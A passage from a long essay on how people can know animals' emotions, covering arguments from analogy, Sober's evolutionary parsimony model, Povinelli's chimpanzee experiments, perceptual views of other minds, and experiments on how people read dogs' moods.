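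Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, think one person's case is enough to generalise from if that person can establish a real link between mental states and behaviour. Hyslop later added that the inference should rest on the assumption that like causes have like effects. If certain states of my brain cause my pain, similar states in another brain should cause pain there. We should not assume that like effects have like causes, since someone else's cry might have a purely physical cause. For animals, this makes the brain more important than the behaviour. It helps the case for dogs, whose brains are built on the same plan as ours, much more than the case for octopuses, however cleverly they behave.

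Benham thinks the objection confuses the size of a sample with how representative it is. A chemist can learn the melting point of gold from one lump because lumps of gold hardly differ in that respect. In an argument from analogy, he says, the degree of similarity matters in the way that sample size matters in a generalisation. He adds that only relevant similarities count, which brings the difficulty back. We can't infer much about whether a dog feels from its having four legs or a liver. Allen-Hermanson notes the complaint that if we knew which similarities counted, we would already have solved the problem of other minds.

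One can avoid generalizing from a single case by starting from humanity instead of oneself. Billions of people feel pain when they burn themselves, and dogs resemble people, so dogs probably feel pain too. But this argument requires already knowing that other people have feelings. Allen-Hermanson asks why we would need analogy for animals if we can know this about people without it.

### A conclusion nobody can check

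The other common objection is that nobody can check the conclusion. If we infer from a few white swans that the next one will be white, we can look at it, but we can't look at another creature's pain. Hyslop and Jackson accept that checking is logically impossible, as Ayer's remark about telepathy suggests, but they doubt that this weakens the inference. According to Allen-Hermanson, they argue that a conclusion we could independently confirm is also one we could independently refute, so being able to check it doesn't make the inference stronger.

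A label that reads "red" on a bottle of wine is equally good evidence of what is inside whether the owner opens the bottle that evening or drops it into the sea. But checking bottles gives us a record of how often labels are right, and we have no such record for feelings. Hyslop and Jackson's reply therefore defends any single inference about an animal, but we still lack the usual way of finding out how reliable such inferences are.

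### Morgan's clocks and his canon

Early comparative psychologists used analogy as their method. *Carving Our Destiny* (2001), a collection of essays on scientific research, quotes George Romanes's plan to start from "the operations of my own individual mind" and infer the mental operations of other organisms from their activities. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan accepted that there was no other place to start, but he worried more than Romanes about how such inferences could go wrong.

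Morgan imagined a chronometer that could reason and wanted to know how other timepieces worked. If it could see only their faces, it would suppose that they all had springs like its own, and it would never think of a pendulum. Morgan then let it open the others, though not itself. It would find chronometers practically identical to itself, similar but simpler timepieces, and a kitchen clock driven by weights. It could be confident about the chronometers and fairly confident about the simpler timepieces, but it should give no opinion on the clock. The other chronometers stand for other people, the simpler timepieces for other vertebrates, and the kitchen clock for insects, crustaceans and molluscs.

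Morgan calls psychology "doubly inductive" because it combines two kinds of induction. In the introspective one, psychologists observe their own experience and work out, for example, how fear goes with the urge to escape. In the objective one, they observe what other creatures do and look for regularities. They then interpret the behaviour in terms of the experience. The two inductions are not successive steps from oneself to other people and then to animals, since Morgan insists that psychologists need both for a neighbour just as much as for a dog. The inference simply becomes less reliable as the other mind becomes less like the observer's. He applied this to children, foreigners and, in the colonial language of his time, "savages", whose minds he thought differed in kind from those of educated Englishmen. As this shows, judgments of how similar others are can be badly wrong.

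To guard against over-interpretation, Morgan proposed that psychologists should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if they can fairly explain it by one lower in the scale of psychological evolution. This rule is now called Morgan's canon. Suppose a female bird has two suitors and picks the brighter one. She might have compared both with an ideal of beauty, or the brighter one might simply have attracted her more. Morgan chooses the second explanation because it does not require her to have ideals. He later added that the canon allows a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal is capable of it.

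Morgan defended his canon on evolutionary grounds, though many later writers treated it as a preference for simple explanations. He argued that higher faculties developed out of lower ones, so any given animal may belong to a lineage that never developed the higher ones, and psychologists should wait for evidence that it did. He admitted that it often seems simpler to suppose that animals reason as we do, but replied that simple explanations are often false. For example, a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation for the canyon of the Colorado, but the river wore it away over ages.

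Morgan attributed emotions to animals despite his canon. He thought it fair to assume that, within the range of experience people and animals share, "their emotional states are of like nature with ours". He described a fox terrier, on seeing an enemy, as full of emotion from its ruffled back to the tip of its tail. He also thought animals could feel sympathy, though not the reflective kind in which people think about another's suffering. On his view, Eleanor's fall could have distressed Grace without Grace thinking about how Eleanor felt.

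### Two urns

Mill and Morgan both assume that one's own case is evidence about others. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2000) asks when that is true. He asks whether knowing that one has a certain mental state when behaving in a certain way adds anything to the behavioural evidence that others have it. He sets aside whether behaviour alone can show that someone has a mental state, since he sees no reason why psychologists could not infer hidden causes from behaviour, as other scientists do.

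Sober argues that one's own case adds nothing by itself. Someone who has a navel may reasonably suppose that other people have one, but Sober, who owns a purple bow tie, should not suppose that other people own one. The observation is similar in both cases, so the difference must come from what else we know about navels and bow ties. Sober takes the general lesson from the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that even a black raven need not support the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black. The other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. If we pick a bird at random and it is a black raven, we are probably in the second world, because that result is about ten times as likely there. The black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black. Without background assumptions, we could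 not say what the bird was evidence for.

Sober applies this to the sample-of-one objection by imagining someone who draws a green ball from one of two urns of coloured balls and wonders what it reveals about the other urn. Even a thousand green balls would reveal nothing if the contents of the urns are unrelated, but a single ball is informative if the same person filled both urns from the same sack. The main issue is therefore whether one's own mind and the other mind are correlated, not the size of the sample. The claim that they are uncorrelated is a factual one, and it needs support as much as the opposite claim does.

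Correlations usually have a common cause. Siblings may both speak Korean, for example, because their parents do. The most important common cause of correlations between minds is ancestry. Every person shares ancestors with every other person and, further back, with every dog, octopus and oyster.

### Counting evolutionary changes

When biologists use species' traits to work out their shared ancestry, they prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, a principle called parsimony. For example, sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles do not. If the common ancestor of all three was wingless, a tree that groups the two birds together requires wings to evolve only once, while a tree that groups robins with crocodiles requires at least two changes.

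Sober applies parsimony to minds, and the chimpanzee Mama's embrace of Jan van Hooff can serve as an example. Suppose a person embraces an old friend out of gladness, and a chimpanzee also embraces an old friend. The chimpanzee's embrace could come from gladness or from something else, perhaps a greeting habit that involves no feeling. Suppose also that distant ancestors of both species did not embrace at all. If gladness causes both embraces, it may have evolved just once, in a common ancestor that passed it on to both species. If something else causes the chimpanzee's embrace, there must have been at least two changes. The hypothesis that the chimpanzee is glad too is therefore more parsimonious.

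De Waal had already argued this way, and he contrasted two kinds of parsimony. Cognitive parsimony, which psychologists who follow Morgan's canon favor, means crediting an animal with as few advanced mental processes as possible. Evolutionary parsimony means assuming as few separate evolutionary origins as possible. The two can conflict. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (De Waal, 1997) describes a chimpanzee called Georgia who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, mingle casually with the other chimpanzees, wait for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. A psychologist who applied the canon would say she had learned that water and visitors together produce an entertaining commotion. De Waal would ask why we should explain her behavior differently from the same trick played by a child, when the two species are so closely related.

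Neither kind of parsimony is in itself a reason to accept a hypothesis. Sober points out that the canon reduces the risk of crediting an animal with something it lacks, but increases the risk of denying it something it has. He also thinks that evolutionary parsimony matters only to the extent that it indicates which hypothesis is more probable. It does not always favour the hypothesis that the animal has the feeling. If the ancestors of chimpanzees and people already embraced out of unfeeling habit, so that A came first, the two hypotheses require the same number of changes. Someone who thinks that gladness was a late human addition to an old behaviour can therefore accept everything Sober says about parsimony.

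### From parsimony to probability

To connect parsimony with probability, Sober makes three assumptions about how traits evolve.

- **Heritability.** A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor did not. This does not mean that descendants usually resemble their ancestors.
- **Chance.** No outcome is certain or impossible, so every probability is strictly between 0 and 1.
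- **Screening-off.** Once two lineages have split, they evolve independently of each other.

From these he derives an inequality:

Pr(Self has M given Other has M) > Pr(Self has M given Other has A)

My feeling glad when I embrace a friend is more probable if the chimpanzee feels glad too than if it has only the habit of embracing. My gladness is therefore evidence of the chimpanzee's. Applying Bayes' rule means considering how probable an observation is under each hypothesis, even when I am already sure of the observation, as I am of my own feeling.

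A small model shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose the last common ancestor of Self and Other already embraced its friends and was equally likely to have M or A. Suppose also that each lineage has since switched from one to the other with probability e. If Other has M, the ancestor had M with probability 1 − e and A with probability e. Self then has M in two ways. The ancestor may have had M and Self's lineage kept it, which has probability (1 − e)², or the ancestor may have had A and Self's lineage switched, which has probability e². So

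Pr(Self has M given Other has M) = (1 − e)² + e²

If Other has A, one of the two lineages must have switched and the other must not have, for Self to have M. That can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so

Pr(Self has M given Other has A) = 2e(1 − e)

The table gives the results for some invented values of e.

| Chance of a switch (e) | If Other has M | If Other has A | Likelihood ratio |
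|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | about 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | about 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Before we take Self into account, the probability that Other has M is 0.5. Learning that Self has M raises it to 0.82 (odds of about 4.6 to 1) when e is 0.1, but only to 0.52 when e is 0.4. When e is 0.5, a descendant is no more likely to have M if its ancestor did, so heritability fails and Self's having M is no evidence that Other has it.

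The model also helps explain why we should trust the inference more for chimpanzees than for fish. The longer two lineages have been separate, the more chances a trait has had to switch in each, and the closer e comes to 0.5. Sober shows that closer relatives are better guides if traits change at the same rate in every lineage. If rates differ, a close relative whose brain had changed quickly could tell us less about ourselves than a more distant one whose brain had changed slowly.

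The argument works even if feelings cause nothing. The inequality still holds if M and A are by-products of the physical states that produce the embrace, as long as they evolve together with those states. So Harnad's expectation that science will find no causal role for feelings is not an objection to the argument.

The inequality shows the direction of the evidence but not its strength. It holds whether the figures are 0.98 and 0.02 or 0.52 and 0.48, and nobody knows the value of e for gladness. It also doesn't settle whether the chimpanzee is more likely than not to be glad, because that depends partly on how likely we thought it was beforehand. De Waal called it a leap of faith to assume that related species have related feelings. Sober gives a reason for that assumption, but he cannot say how strong the reason is.

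Sober admits that we may need some tentative opinions about who else has M before we can know that M is heritable. He doesn't think this defeats his argument, because he is asking only whether one's own case should change those opinions. But it means that his argument cannot help someone in radical doubt, who has no such opinions to start from.

### When the inference fails

The parsimony argument works only if the behaviour is homologous. Some ants capture the young of other colonies, which biologists have called slave-making, but we should not infer that the ants have a slaveholder's motives. Many closer relatives of humans and of these ants do not do this, so the behaviour almost certainly evolved separately in each. Explaining it then requires two evolutionary changes whether or not the motives are the same, so parsimony favours neither hypothesis. Sober distinguishes "parsimonious anthropomorphism"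 from "naive anthropomorphism."

Grace's behaviour may not meet this condition. Mice, rabbits and cattle are all more closely related to people than elephants are, and none of them is known for propping up fallen companions. If elephants and people evolved this behaviour separately, Sober's argument does not support the view that Grace felt compassion, even though she resembled a person helping a friend to her feet. A defender could look for a more widespread response that underlies the lifting, such as agitation when a companion is in distress. If that response is homologous across mammals, the argument applies to it, though it would support a simpler feeling than compassion. The trembling of a frightened dog is a better case than either, because so many mammals tremble or freeze when they are in danger.

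Different neural machinery also undermines the inference. Suppose one kind of brain state produces the behaviour in Self, another kind produces it in Other, and their ancestor had neither. At least two changes must then have occurred whether Other's brain state is a different way of being glad or a way of embracing without gladness, so parsimony does not help us choose between these possibilities. Morgan's kitchen clock illustrates the same problem. An octopus that guards a wounded arm may be in pain, but its nervous system evolved largely apart from ours, so we can infer little about its state from our own pain.

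An inference that fails in this way gives us no evidence either way about whether the animal feels anything. Sober stresses that behaviour itself is also evidence about minds, and that much of our confidence about other people presumably rests on it. He also says that his argument gives no one grounds for denying that people outside their own group have minds. He speculates that our own case is no evidence about the minds of extraterrestrials with whom we share no ancestors, and arguably none about computers either, so we would have to judge both on their behaviour alone.

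### What chimpanzees know about seeing

The best-known recent attack on analogy came from experiments with chimpanzees. In *Toward a Science of Other Minds* (2000), Daniel Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone argue that the method rests on two doubtful assumptions: that people can reliably tell by introspection which of their mental states cause which of their actions, and that when another species acts as people do, it has similar psychological reasons.

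As a test case, Povinelli's team asked whether chimpanzees understand that others see. They let chimpanzees beg for food from people, only some of whom could see them. In some conditions the chimpanzees were good at choosing someone who could see them, but they were surprisingly poor at carrying this over to new conditions. Povinelli concluded that they were following rules about which way a person's body and face were pointing, and did not think of the person as seeing anything.

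The "reinterpretation hypothesis" explains how chimpanzees could deceive one another, bear grudges and make up after fights without thinking about each other's minds, implausible as that may seem. Povinelli and his co-authors set it out in passages reproduced in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*. They propose that most of these behaviours evolved long before anybody could think about mental states, and that humans later acquired that ability and began to describe their old behaviours in a new way. A man who makes up with his brother may tell himself that he did it because he knew his brother was hurt, when much older mechanisms would have led him to do it anyway. If so, his explanation is a poor guide to why he acted, even though the behaviour was his own.

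The attack concerns only second-order mental states, which are thoughts about mental states, such as the belief that a rival can see a banana. Wanting the banana and being afraid of the rival are first-order states. The abstract of *Toward a Science of Other Minds* grants that chimpanzees "and most other species may be said to possess mental states". A chimpanzee that understands nothing about seeing can still be terrified of a leopard. The experiments are relevant only to animal emotions that require thoughts about another's mind, as guilt and the reflective kind of compassion perhaps do.

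Sober reaches a similar position on chimpanzees with a different argument. He assumes that they have first-order states and asks whether they also have second-order ones. Either way, each kind of state has to evolve at least once, so parsimony doesn't favour either answer. Under Morgan's canon, we would conclude that chimpanzees lack second-order states, but Sober says we should stay agnostic until researchers find something that chimpanzees would do only, or mainly, if they had them. If chimpanzees then do it, parsimony favours explaining the behaviour as we explain it in humans.

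In *Folk Physics for Apes*, a book about what chimpanzees understand of tools, Povinelli and Giambrone published a version of the attack and promised to expose the "logical weakness" of analogy. The philosopher Colin Allen replied in *A Skeptic's Progress* (2002) that everybody knew analogies are not proofs. He also accused them of confusing two questions, whether other minds exist and how closely animal minds resemble ours. Only someone who doubts that other minds exist has to begin from introspection, so its limits matter much less to a psychologist comparing apes with people.

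His most persuasive point is that the experiments themselves depend on comparing behaviour. Povinelli's chimpanzees learned differently from children who took the same tests, so we should now think the minds of chimpanzees and children are less similar than we did before. This difference rightly weakens the analogy between them, but it doesn't show that reasoning from analogy is flawed.

One of the tool experiments shows how useful such tests can be. The chimpanzees could pull food towards them with either a rigid rake or a floppy one that would not work. As a group they picked each equally often, but a chimpanzee called Jadine picked the rigid one eight times out of eight, and seemed to understand why it worked. Then the researchers remembered that she was afraid of rubber snakes. They gave her two rakes, each with one rigid and one floppy arm, and put food by the rigid arm of one and the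 floppy arm of the other. This time she did no better than chance. Her earlier choices had apparently come from avoiding something that looked like a snake, rather than from a human understanding of the tool. The researchers' explanation still attributed fear to her, and nobody seems to have objected.

Allen also points out that Povinelli himself relies on analogy. Povinelli's seven chimpanzees grew up in concrete and chain-link enclosures without adults to learn from, so they might not have been typical. In the book, Povinelli notes that they learned to use tools perfectly well, and he treats them as not very different from wild chimpanzees. But he refuses to accept competence with tools as evidence that chimpanzees think like humans. His comparison is somewhat defensible because two chimpanzees are more closely related than a chimpanzee and a person, and it would carry more weight under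 Sober's model. Allen grants it some plausibility for this reason, but it is still an argument from analogy.

Later results also made the chimpanzees' failure less clear. Brian Hare and his colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking animal preferred to go for a piece that a barrier hid from its rival. When only the dominant chimpanzee could see one of the pieces, it tended to take the piece in the open first, and so got both. Hare suggests that chimpanzees do better in this contest because competing for food comes more naturally to them than asking a human for it. In 2002 Allen considered neither set of results definitive. Povinelli remained unconvinced, and in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020) he concluded that researchers on higher-order thought in animals were stuck on conceptual problems they had mostly failed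 to notice.

### Combining analogy with explanation

Both sides in this dispute agree that resemblance is some evidence but can mislead. In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, the philosopher Niccolò Negro and the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik try to work out what else is needed. They compare the problem to others in which scientists extrapolate from a well-known case to a less familiar one, such as testing a cancer drug on mice before giving it to patients. Here the well-known case is the healthy human adult, and the less familiar one may be an infant, a crab or a patient with brain damage.

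Any such extrapolation must tell researchers something about the unfamiliar case without assuming what they want to show, a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Researchers must also explain why the differences between the two cases do not matter. Analogy copes with the circle because it starts from resemblances that anyone can observe, but it offers no way of deciding which differences are important. The main alternative is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that accounts for the observations better than its rivals. This method could in principle show which differences matter, but Negro and Mudrik think it runs into the circle, because our theories of how consciousness explains behaviour come from studying people, and we want to know whether they also apply to crabs.

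They propose combining the methods under the name analogical abduction. To study pain, for example, researchers first collect observations of people in pain, such as how they protect an injury and how their behaviour changes after a painkiller. They then make similar observations of an animal and find relevant resemblances. They also need a good model of how these observations relate to pain in people. The resemblances then justify the hypothesis that the animal feels pain and that this pain is connected with its behaviour in the same way. If no rival hypothesis does better, they conclude that the animal probably feels pain.

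The connection can run in either direction. On some theories, consciousness makes certain abilities possible, so a researcher who finds the ability infers consciousness as its cause. On others, consciousness consists of certain brain processes. According to recurrent processing theory, these are feedback loops in the sensory areas. A researcher who finds such loops in an animal can infer that it is conscious because the loops would explain its consciousness, much as someone can infer from freezing weather that a car won't start.

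Researchers can use Sober's argument to compare two hypotheses. The hypothesis that pain underlies protective behaviour in both people and their close relatives requires only one evolutionary origin, while the hypothesis that pain underlies it only in people requires an extra change. If Sober's conditions hold, this difference gives researchers a reason to treat the resemblance as more than coincidence.

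The combined method requires a good model of how consciousness works in people, but researchers have many rival theories and do not agree on which is right. Nobody can say how similar an animal must be to people, or how many resemblances are enough, to justify the inference. Negro and Mudrik therefore describe current arguments of this kind as weak in a technical sense. Such arguments can make it reasonable to propose that an animal is conscious and to test the proposal further, but not yet to accept it as true. Negro and Mudrik apply this verdict to all the unfamiliar cases at once, though the evidence that a chimpanzee is conscious is clearly better than the evidence for a crab, because chimpanzees have brains similar to ours and share a recent ancestor with us.

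## Whether emotion can be seen without inference

Analogy and inference to the best explanation are both ways of inferring what a creature feels from what it does. Some philosophers think this is the wrong place to start. On their view, a mother whose child is screaming at a large dog sees that the child is afraid, without having to infer it from the noise and the open mouth. If she can sometimes see that a dog is afraid too, neither belief is a guess, and the shared-uncertainty argument starts from a mistaken assumption.

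Alva Noë makes this complaint against Safina, who thinks that "ultimately we guess" at what others feel. In his review for NPR, Noë agrees with Safina that animals have rich mental lives and that it is unreasonable to doubt whether they grieve, but he objects to the theory behind Safina's view. Behaviourists held that we have only outward behaviour to go on, and that behaviour alone can never prove anything about a mind. According to Noë, Safina rejects the second claim but keeps the first, and so has to describe his own conclusions as speculation.

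Noë's counterexamples come from daily life. A pedestrian can see that a driver has seen her. Parents do not usually need to guess whether a child is furious or joyful. Noë does not infer his partner's irritation from her words and actions, because she expresses it in them. He calls a glowing smile "the veritable face" of a positive emotion, not evidence for it. He thinks people can sometimes see pleasure in a baby elephant's face in the same way.

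Noë accepts that minds are sometimes hidden. People fake smiles and suppress them, and nobody could play cards or negotiate without concealing something. But he denies that such cases are typical. People do have to guess about Safina's stranger in the street, and Noë thinks it is a mistake to model our knowledge of companions on that encounter.

Noë can accept premise 1 of the shared-uncertainty argument if directly verifying a feeling means having it oneself, since he can see that his partner is irritated without having her irritation himself. He rejects the stronger reading that many defenders rely on, that feelings are always hidden behind behaviour and we can only infer them.

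Noë also argues that people care about animals first, rather than because evidence has convinced them that animals feel, and that caring allows them to perceive animals' minds fully. Someone who lives with a dog does notice things that a visitor misses, but affection may also lead people to see what isn't there. *Paw-spective shift* (Molinaro and Wynne, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who were more attached to their pets attributed more complex emotions to them. We can't tell from that correlation whether the more attached owners perceived emotions that others missed or imagined them.

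### Expressions and symptoms

Noë's remark about the smile resembles a distinction Ludwig Wittgenstein drew in *The Blue Book* between symptoms and criteria. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A sore throat is a symptom, because they have learned from experience to associate it with the disease. Finding the bacillus is the criterion, because that is what they mean by "angina". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein connected symptoms with making hypotheses, and criteria with the rules for using a word.

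Wittgenstein's followers apply this to feelings. Wincing and nursing a hurt limb are part of what people mean by "pain", and children learn the word together with the behaviour. Andrews called a smile a symptom of an experience, and they would say she misdescribed the connection. But the connection can't be strictly logical either, because an actor can wince without pain. Philosophers have found it hard to describe a connection that is weaker than a definition but stronger than a correlation.

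Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor suggested in 1965 that behaviour need only be evidence of feelings. Physicists use a plausible theory that predicts well to detect particles they cannot observe. Children may pick up a similar theory about feelings as they learn to talk, or they may be born able to explain behaviour this way. People could then find it impossible to think of pain without thinking of wincing, even though wincing was only evidence of pain.

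Wittgenstein briefly extended his view to animals. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he remarks that we can hardly imagine a stone having sensations, but that when we look at a wriggling fly the difficulty vanishes and pain seems able to get a foothold. This is a good description of how the fly strikes us. But Allen-Hermanson mentions insects that ignore a broken limb and go on feeding or mating even after being cut in half. The word "pain" seems to fit the wriggling but not the feeding, so we need some way of deciding which behaviour matters more.

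### Seeing that someone is angry

Fred Dretske distinguishes seeing a thing from seeing that something is the case. A person can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat, and Sally can likewise see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger. To distinguish this from a lucky guess, Dretske adds the condition that, in the circumstances, Tom would not look angry to Sally unless he was angry. Tom's wife may meet this condition when a stranger would not.

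The condition applies equally well to animals. A keeper sees that an elephant is afraid if, in those circumstances, it would not look afraid to her unless it was. Researchers can partly test this by trying to make an animal look afraid or guilty when it probably has no reason to be. But Dretske's account covers only how we know what others think and feel. He holds that we presuppose, rather than know, that they have minds at all. Nobody objects to presupposing this about Tom, but people disagree about whether lobsters have minds at all.

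John McDowell also wants to use perception to answer the radical sceptic. He holds that when behaviour really expresses pain, an observer can see that the person is in pain. A sceptic might object that a perfect faker looks just like someone in pain, so the observer sees only behaviour in both cases and never the pain itself. McDowell denies that the two cases have this in common, because the faker's behaviour only appears to express pain. The observer may not be able to tell which case is which. But someone who once mistook a coil of rope for a snake can still see a snake when there is one, and in McDowell's view a fallible ability can give us knowledge when it works.

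McDowell's theory may be right about what knowledge is, but it gives little practical help. An owner who accepts it still has to find out whether a whimper expresses pain or a desire for food.

Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who start from how experience presents itself, reached a similar view. Max Scheler wrote that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing. He distinguished three ways of responding to a crying child. We may see the face without seeing distress in it, see the distress and remain indifferent, or see the distress and feel for the child. The second case counts against Noë's view because it suggests that a person can perceive a feeling accurately without caring about it.

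Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that we find another person's consciousness in how they deal with the world, and *Sharing the Flesh of the World* extends this to dogs and other animals. Watching a dog chase a squirrel is unlike watching a rock roll down a hill, because the dog is visibly trying to do something. The paper also argues that inferring a dog's consciousness by analogy is circular, because to compare a dog's expression with mine, I must first perceive it as an expression, and then I already take the dog to be conscious.

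Mill could reply that he compares burns and cries, which he can describe without assuming that anyone feels anything. The paper's positive claim also seems to attribute subjectivity to too many animals. It holds that anyone who denies that animals have subjectivity must also deny that they behave, but an oyster behaves when it shuts its shell, and people may reasonably doubt that it has feelings.

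### On a par because known

Dale Jamieson defended our everyday confidence about animals in *Science, Knowledge, and Animal Minds* (1998). He starts from Hume, who thought no truth more evident than that animals think and reason, and argues that Hume was right to take seriously our ordinary practice of attributing mental states to them. He attributes any reluctance among philosophers and scientists to accept animal minds mainly to their philosophy and science rather than to anything about animals. "Perceptualism" is the view that people know other minds much as they know everyday objects, and Allen-Hermanson lists Jamieson among those who apply it to animals.

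A vet who stands clear of a frightened horse's hind legs has not first established that horses have minds, and it would be strange to tell her she should have. But ordinary practice is a less helpful guide when people's practices differ. Many people who would never doubt that a dog feels pain will hook a fish without a thought, while others find the sight unbearable.

If perceptualism is true, human and animal emotions may be on a par because people sometimes know about both. This parity covers fewer cases than the shared-uncertainty argument, which applies even to oysters and oaks because nobody can directly verify any other being's feelings. People can perceive feelings only in creatures that express them recognisably. In those cases, though, perception supports a stronger conclusion, because it gives people a reason to believe that an animal is afraid, for example, and shared uncertainty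 does not.

Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, come close to this position. They say that we need no experiment to conclude that animals can fear a predator or desire food, and that perhaps the same kinds of observation justify our belief that other people have these states. They note that some researchers treat happiness and grief as more problematic, but they doubt that there is a principled way to draw the line. A perceptualist could draw a rough line based on how long an emotion takes to show. Fear often shows within seconds, while grief shows over days or weeks, partly in what the bereaved no longer do. When Grace stood quietly by Eleanor's body, nobody could have seen at a glance whether she was grieving.

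### Fast inference, error and disagreement

Allen-Hermanson asks how perceptualists can be sure that people are not making inferences too quickly to notice. A chess master may see at once that a position is lost, but only because of years of study. A perceptualist can answer that ordinary vision may work in much the same way. Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the nineteenth century that seeing itself depends on unconscious inference, and nobody concludes that we merely guess at tables and chairs. But if the brain infers a dog's fear from its posture and surroundings, we still need to ask how reliably it does so, just as we would if Mill made the inference deliberately.

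Perceptualists also have more trouble explaining mistakes about animals than mistakes about people. With people, they can say that perception relies on background assumptions, such as that the person in front of us is not a puppet controlled by Martians. We can safely ignore such puppets because they would be highly unusual. Allen-Hermanson points out that we don't know what to assume about fish or insects. We often discover that we have misjudged a friend, but we can't easily identify our errors about fish because we are unsure which of our beliefs about them are correct.

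People seldom disagree about whether a tree is nearby, so if they simply perceived animals' minds, we would expect them to agree about those too. Perceptualists could reply that people disagree more about some animals than others. Few dispute that a howling dog with a crushed paw is in pain, but many dispute that a trout on a hook is. Harnad found the fish's suffering patently obvious, while others watch the same struggle and do not see suffering. This suggests that perception may give us knowledge about dogs' pain without settling the question for trout.

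Some followers of Edmund Husserl compare seeing a mind to seeing a cat that lies partly under a blanket. We see a whole cat, though only its head and tail are visible. But while we can lift the blanket, we have no similar way to uncover the rest of a feeling. Because of such difficulties, some philosophers combine perception with inference.

### The guilty look

Many owners say they can see guilt in a dog that has stolen food. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this in 2009 with fourteen dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. When the owners came back, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them in a friendly way. Some of the scolded dogs had not eaten the treat.

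Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* reports that dogs were more likely to show the guilty look after a scolding, whether or not they had misbehaved. Horowitz found that scolding had its strongest effect on the dogs that had obeyed. If the look showed guilt about the treat, the dogs that had eaten it should have looked guiltier. Dogs may look this way because they have learned that it ends a scolding sooner.

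Julie Hecht and two colleagues later asked whether owners could tell from a dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food while they were out. Hecht writes that they could not when they had only the dog's behaviour to go on. A dog that looks guilty to its owner may well have done nothing. The owners were judging their own dogs, so they should have been as well placed as Tom's wife, but they did not meet Dretske's condition.

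The owners may still have been right that something was wrong, since a dog that lowers its head when a person shouts may be afraid, and fear is an emotion too. Horowitz also did not show that dogs never feel guilt, because a dog might feel guilty without showing it in this particular way. She corrected a specific interpretation of one look, and she did so without any access to what the dogs felt.

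### Oliver and the vacuum cleaner

The animal welfare scientist Holly Molinaro and the psychologist Clive Wynne tested how people judge a dog's mood. According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, Molinaro filmed her father with his dog Oliver in situations meant to be pleasant, such as play or praise, and in others meant to be unpleasant, such as a reprimand or the presence of a cat.

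In the first experiment, 400 college students watched footage of a dog named Oliver. When they saw the whole scene, they could tell the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones. When Molinaro blacked out everything except the dog, their average ratings no longer differed between the two.

For the second experiment, with 513 other participants, she combined Oliver's reaction to one thing with footage of another, so he might seem to be looking at a toy when he had been looking at a vacuum cleaner. On average, the participants rated him happy in pleasant situations and sad in unpleasant ones, whatever he was doing. In Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025), Molinaro says that people described the same behaviour as bad and agitated when it was shown with a vacuum cleaner, but as happy and calm when it was shown with a leash.

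Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* adds that most participants claimed to be judging by the dog's behaviour and not the background, even though their ratings followed background cues such as the leash. If people can be this wrong about what their judgments depend on, the feeling of simply seeing an emotion, which perceptualists often appeal to, is poor evidence that no inference took place.

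However, it was reasonable for them to use the background. A dog that dislikes vacuum cleaners probably is unhappy when one appears, and the background misled people only because Molinaro had edited it. A perceptualist could say that we normally perceive behaviour in its setting, so blacking out the room removes part of what we would see. The trembling dog in the bath, for example, looks frightened partly because of the thunder outside.

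The results also depend on the researchers' assumption that Oliver's mood was good in good situations and bad in bad ones. Nobody measured what he felt, and the participants judged his mood by the situation too. If Oliver moved in much the same way in both kinds of situation, the blacked-out clips contained little for anyone to detect. Zsófia Virányi, who studies dog cognition in Vienna, told Science News that the results concern how people read this dog in these situations, and that floppy-eared dogs like Oliver are much harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears.

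Other researchers have used different standards of accuracy. For *The Role of Experience in the Human Perception of Emotion in Dogs*, Wan had eight behavioural experts rate 30 short videos, selected 16 partly by how well the experts agreed, and then surveyed 2,163 members of the public. This avoids relying on one filmmaker's assumptions, though experts can share a mistake. In *Evaluation of indicators of acute emotional states in dogs*, trained coders generally rated dogs as the researchers had expected: excited and happy when playing with toys, calm and happy when petted, and unhappy when travelling by car or left alone. But the coders may have given higher arousal scores to dogs that moved more, and a dog can be highly aroused while standing still.

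Experience with dogs doesn't reliably help people read their emotions. In Molinaro and Wynne's first experiment, people with more experience were less likely to recognise negative states, but other studies have found that experience improves people's readings. In *Paw-spective shift*, Molinaro and Wynne tested whether the observer's mood also matters. They showed 291 students pictures of people, landscapes and objects to put them in a good, neutral or bad mood, then had them rate the dogs in nine clips of Oliver and two others, all on black backgrounds. The pictures changed the students' moods but not their ratings of the dogs.

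They then repeated the test on 296 other students with pictures of dogs. This time students in a good mood rated the dogs as sadder than students in a bad mood did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The effect was small, with mood group accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. An owner could not tell from these results which way to correct for her own mood.

### Reading human faces

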